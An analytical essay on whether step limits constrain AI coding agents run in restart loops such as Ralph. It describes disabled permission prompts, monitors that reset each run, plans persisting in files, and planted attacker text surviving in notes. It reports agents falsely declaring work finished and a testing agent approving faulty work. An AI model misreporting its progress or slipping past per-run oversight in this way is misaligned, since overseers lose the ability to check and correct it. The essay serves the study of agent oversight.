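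Waiting for a person takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. Suppose an agent runs for 10 minutes before reaching its step limit, then waits 10 minutes for approval to continue. Removing the approval halves the total time. If a faster model does the same work in one minute, removing the approval cuts the total from 11 minutes to one.

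The history of step limits mostly fits Gwern's argument, which is about agents in general. Microsoft, LangChain and Cursor all raised their limits, partly because users complained. Anthropic's depth limit is an exception. The company cut it from five layers to one before settling on three. Gwern allows for such cases, noting that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

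Drexler expected people to keep control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are high, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. He may still prove right about decisions such as whether to start a project. Whether to let an agent take another 25 steps is a much smaller decision, and users have been quick to stop making it themselves.

### The length of a run and the reach of a goal

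Drexler's argument depends on the goal being near, but a step limit only makes the run short. A long run can have a narrow goal, as in the experiments by Liu, Mang and colleagues, where an agent uses 100 million tokens to pack shapes into a small space. An agent can also pursue a distant goal in short runs, for example by taking 25 steps each night towards building a company.

The distant goal can come from a person who divides a project into runs, or from a plan that an earlier run left in a file. It could also come from the model itself. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk, has discussed the possibility that a model trained in separate episodes develops goals that extend beyond them. The length of a run doesn't show whether a model has such a goal, but a model with no way to pass on work could do little to pursue it in 25 steps.

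Agents may also pass work on to each other without anyone having planned it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that separately launched agents had kept a joint effort going for several days.

### Restarting an agent on the same instructions

The simplest way to carry out a long project in short runs is a script that starts a coding agent again whenever it stops. The developer Geoffrey Huntley described this method in July 2025 and named it Ralph, after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons* who keeps going despite every setback. It went viral in the last weeks of that year, according to Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*. In outline, the script does this:

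```
repeat forever:
    start a new agent with the text of prompt.md
    wait until the agent stops
```

The file prompt.md never has to change. According to *The Ralph Wiggum Loop from First Principles*, it tells the agent to study the specifications, find the plan, pick the most important task, complete it, update the plan and commit the result (save a labelled version of the code in git, a program that keeps a project's history).

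Suppose the plan for a small online shop lists a product page, a basket and a payment form. The first agent reads the plan, builds the product page, marks it as done and commits the code. The agent then stops, and its context is lost. The script starts a second agent with the same prompt, but the plan on disk has changed, so this agent builds the basket. A third builds the payment form. The script then starts a fourth agent even though the plan is complete.

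A step limit on each agent would not end this loop, because the script starts the next run whether the last one finished its task, reached its limit or crashed. The limit determines how often the context is cleared, but the total number of steps keeps growing until someone stops the script. Huntley's version also turns off Claude Code's permission requests, so no one has to approve anything during or between runs.

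DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* lists some of the results. One loop produced six code projects overnight. Another planned and carried out the reorganization of an existing program in six hours. Huntley used the method to create a programming language called Cursed, with a standard library and three separate implementations. These are enthusiasts' accounts, and they show that such loops can produce large amounts of working material, but not how good it is. One early user said only that "dumb things can work surprisingly well" when asked in October 2025 whether he recommended the method.

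Ralph is an odd test of the disagreement between Drexler and Ngo. Each run resembles one of Drexler's services, since a fixed model starts without memory, does one task and stops. Ngo's overseer does run for an arbitrarily long time, but it is a script of a few lines that cannot plan. Drexler was right that short tasks can add up to a long project, but the long-term goal remains in the prompt and the plan, and each short run serves it.

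A written plan is still better than a goal that exists only inside a model, because a person can open the plan and change it. But the agents also update it on every run, so after a hundred runs it may contain a good deal that no person asked for.

### Notes for the next shift

Restarting works badly if the next agent can't tell what the last one did. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Even with compaction, a leading model given a one-sentence prompt such as "build a clone of claude.ai" could not produce a professional-quality web application.

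The agents failed in two ways. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature, so the next agent had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time repairing the program. Later in a project, an agent would see that many features already worked and declare the whole job finished.

Anthropic's design gives the first run a different job from the rest. An initializer agent writes three things:

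- a script that starts the program, so that later agents don't have to work out how;
- a progress file, claude-progress.txt, in which each agent records what it did;
- a list of every feature the finished program needs, all marked as failing.

It then makes the first commit. The list for the copy of claude.ai had more than 200 entries. One is "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", with five steps for checking it.

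*Seven Mental · 心智七篇* summarizes the routine for every later run. The agent reads the progress file and the git history, picks one feature, builds it and tests it in a browser. It then commits the code and changes the feature's mark from failing to passing. The agent may change only that mark, not the feature's description. According to the summary, the feature list is in JSON, a structured format, because agents are less likely to make stray edits to it than to ordinary text. This suggests that the limit on edits is an instruction to the agent and is not enforced.

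The list deals with the second failure, because an agent that thinks the job is finished can see 140 features still marked as failing. It also settles the distant goal at the start. But in this design, an agent expanded one sentence from a person into more than 200 requirements, so anyone who wants control over the project should probably read the list before the second run begins.

Handing over takes steps. Take again the task that needs 200 steps of work under a limit of 25 per run. If each agent spends 5 steps reading notes and 2 writing them, only 18 are left for the work, and the task takes 12 runs instead of 8. In general, for a task of *T* steps, a limit of *L* and a handover that takes *h* steps,

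```
runs = T / (L − h), rounded up
```

With a limit of 10, each run has 3 working steps and the task takes 67 runs. With a limit of 7, the agents spend every step reading and writing notes, and the task never gets done. A short enough step limit therefore does prevent a project from being completed. A project also can't be completed if some part of it can't be divided and doesn't fit in one run, which is where Ngo's point about indivisible work applies. Limits this short would also prevent most ordinary work, so few developers would choose them.

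Coding agents now do part of the handover automatically. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the project's recent commits and notes that the model saved in earlier sessions, such as build commands and mistakes to avoid. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes (roughly 4,000 words), whichever comes first. A new session in 2026 therefore starts with much more context than a new topic in Bing Chat did.

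### Limits on the number of restarts

If each run has at most *L* steps and the agent can start at most *R* runs, the project can take at most *L* × *R* steps. A step limit therefore bounds the whole project only if the number of runs is also limited, and few current methods limit it.

Anthropic released its own Ralph plugin for Claude Code in December 2025. As DreamHost notes, it replaces Huntley's script with a stop hook, code that the harness runs when an agent is about to finish. The hook sends the agent back to work. The user can set a maximum number of iterations, for example between 20 and 50, and a phrase that the agent must output when the task is complete. Only the maximum guarantees that the loop ends, because the model may never output the phrase. At 25 steps per iteration, 50 iterations would allow 1,250 steps.

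Other systems restart an agent after a failure. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long tasks that records every event of a session in a log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one starts, fetches the log and continues from the last event. This protects the work, but a step counter kept only in the harness's memory could reset, as Docker's spending counters do after a restart. The new harness could avoid this by counting the steps in the log. Anthropic does not say how the service handles counters or whether it limits restarts.

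Runs can also start on a schedule. In *Software That Debugs Itself While I Sleep*, Tunguz (2026) describes a Ralph loop that looks for tasks his AI tools failed at during the day and revises the instructions each night until they work. Tunguz is an investor describing his own set-up, so this is an illustration, not a test. A nightly schedule limits how often runs start but not how many there can be in total.

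| What starts the next run | What carries over | Limit on restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Huntley's script | Files, the plan and git history | None |
| Anthropic's Ralph plugin | The same, and the session's history | A maximum that the user can set |
| Anthropic's hosted service, after a crash | The full log of the session | None described |
| Claude Code's desktop app, after a usage limit resets | The interrupted session | The weekly allowance |
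| Tunguz's nightly schedule | The revised instructions | None described |

Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening from a shell script and a JSON file, and that most of what Google and Anthropic add makes the pattern recoverable, secure and easier to observe. So if a provider strictly limited restarts in its own product, users could still write the loop themselves. A spending limit on their accounts would continue to apply, because every run has to call the model.

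### How risk builds up over runs

A short run is safer than a long one, but a project made of short runs may be no safer than one long run. Suppose that each step has a probability *p* of a serious error, such as deleting the wrong data, and that the steps are independent. For *r* runs of *n* steps each, the chance of at least one serious error is

```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × r)
```

The formula contains only the product of *n* and *r*, so forty runs of 25 steps carry exactly the same risk as one run of 1,000. With *p* at 0.1%, the risk grows like this:

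| Runs of 25 steps | Total steps | Chance of at least one serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 250 | 22% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 99.3% |

The last row represents one run for each feature on a list of 200. A developer who tests an agent on single runs would see a failure about once in 40 attempts and might consider that acceptable, but the whole project is almost certain to include at least one failure. Keeping the risk below 5% over 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in 20,000 per step.

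The figure of 0.1% is an illustration, and real steps are not independent. A restart may lower the error rate if agents make more mistakes as their context fills up. If the rate in one long run averaged 0.2% per step, the risk of at least one error in 1,000 steps would be 86%, compared with 63% for the same number of steps split into short runs at 0.1%. But a restart can spread a mistake. If one agent writes in the progress file that the tests are safe to run on the live database, every later agent reads this false statement. An attacker's planted text could persist in the same way if an agent copied it into its notes.

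OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The company added a monitor that examines the whole session rather than single actions, and that can pause the session and alert the user. In a project of forty runs, a monitor that starts afresh with every run would not see the whole sequence unless it also read what the earlier runs had done.

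### What a break still gives

The formula assumes that nothing happens between runs, but the risk falls if a person checks the work after each one. If that person notices and reverses the damage in 80% of the runs that contain a serious error, the risk left by each run drops from 2.5% to about 0.5%, and the risk over forty runs drops from 63% to 18%. Checking helps only with reversible damage, so it does not help with an email that the agent has already sent. It also requires forty careful reviews, and Gwern expects people to remove that delay.

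A second agent can do the checking, though it may not do it well at first. In a later design, Anthropic had one agent build an application in stages and another test each stage before the next could begin. One stage had 27 criteria. In early trials the testing agent found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Its judgements became reasonable only after several rounds of revised instructions. The full set-up cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a playable game, while the single agent's game did not respond to the controls.

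A break also clears the context. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Compaction did not fix this, but starting a fresh agent with a written handover did. Starting a new chat also got the Codex agent out of its nine-hour loop.

This benefit depends on the model. The same behaviour had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic removed the restarts and let the agent work in one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the testing to the end. Developers added these breaks to improve the work and removed them when they no longer helped, so anyone who relies on them for human review can't assume that the next version of a harness will still have them.

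Finally, when a run ends, the agent loses whatever nobody wrote down. This can be useful for control, because an agent has to leave some trace of a plan outside the model to continue it across several runs, and a person might find that trace. This is less reassuring in a large project, where the trace could be anywhere in thousands of lines of code and notes.

The loss also affects a user's instructions. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, until it trained them to do better. A restart loop avoids part of that problem by giving every new agent the full prompt. But the prompt file doesn't include instructions the user typed mid-run. If the user told the agent at step 12 to leave the billing code alone, and neither recorded it, the next agent starts without that restriction.
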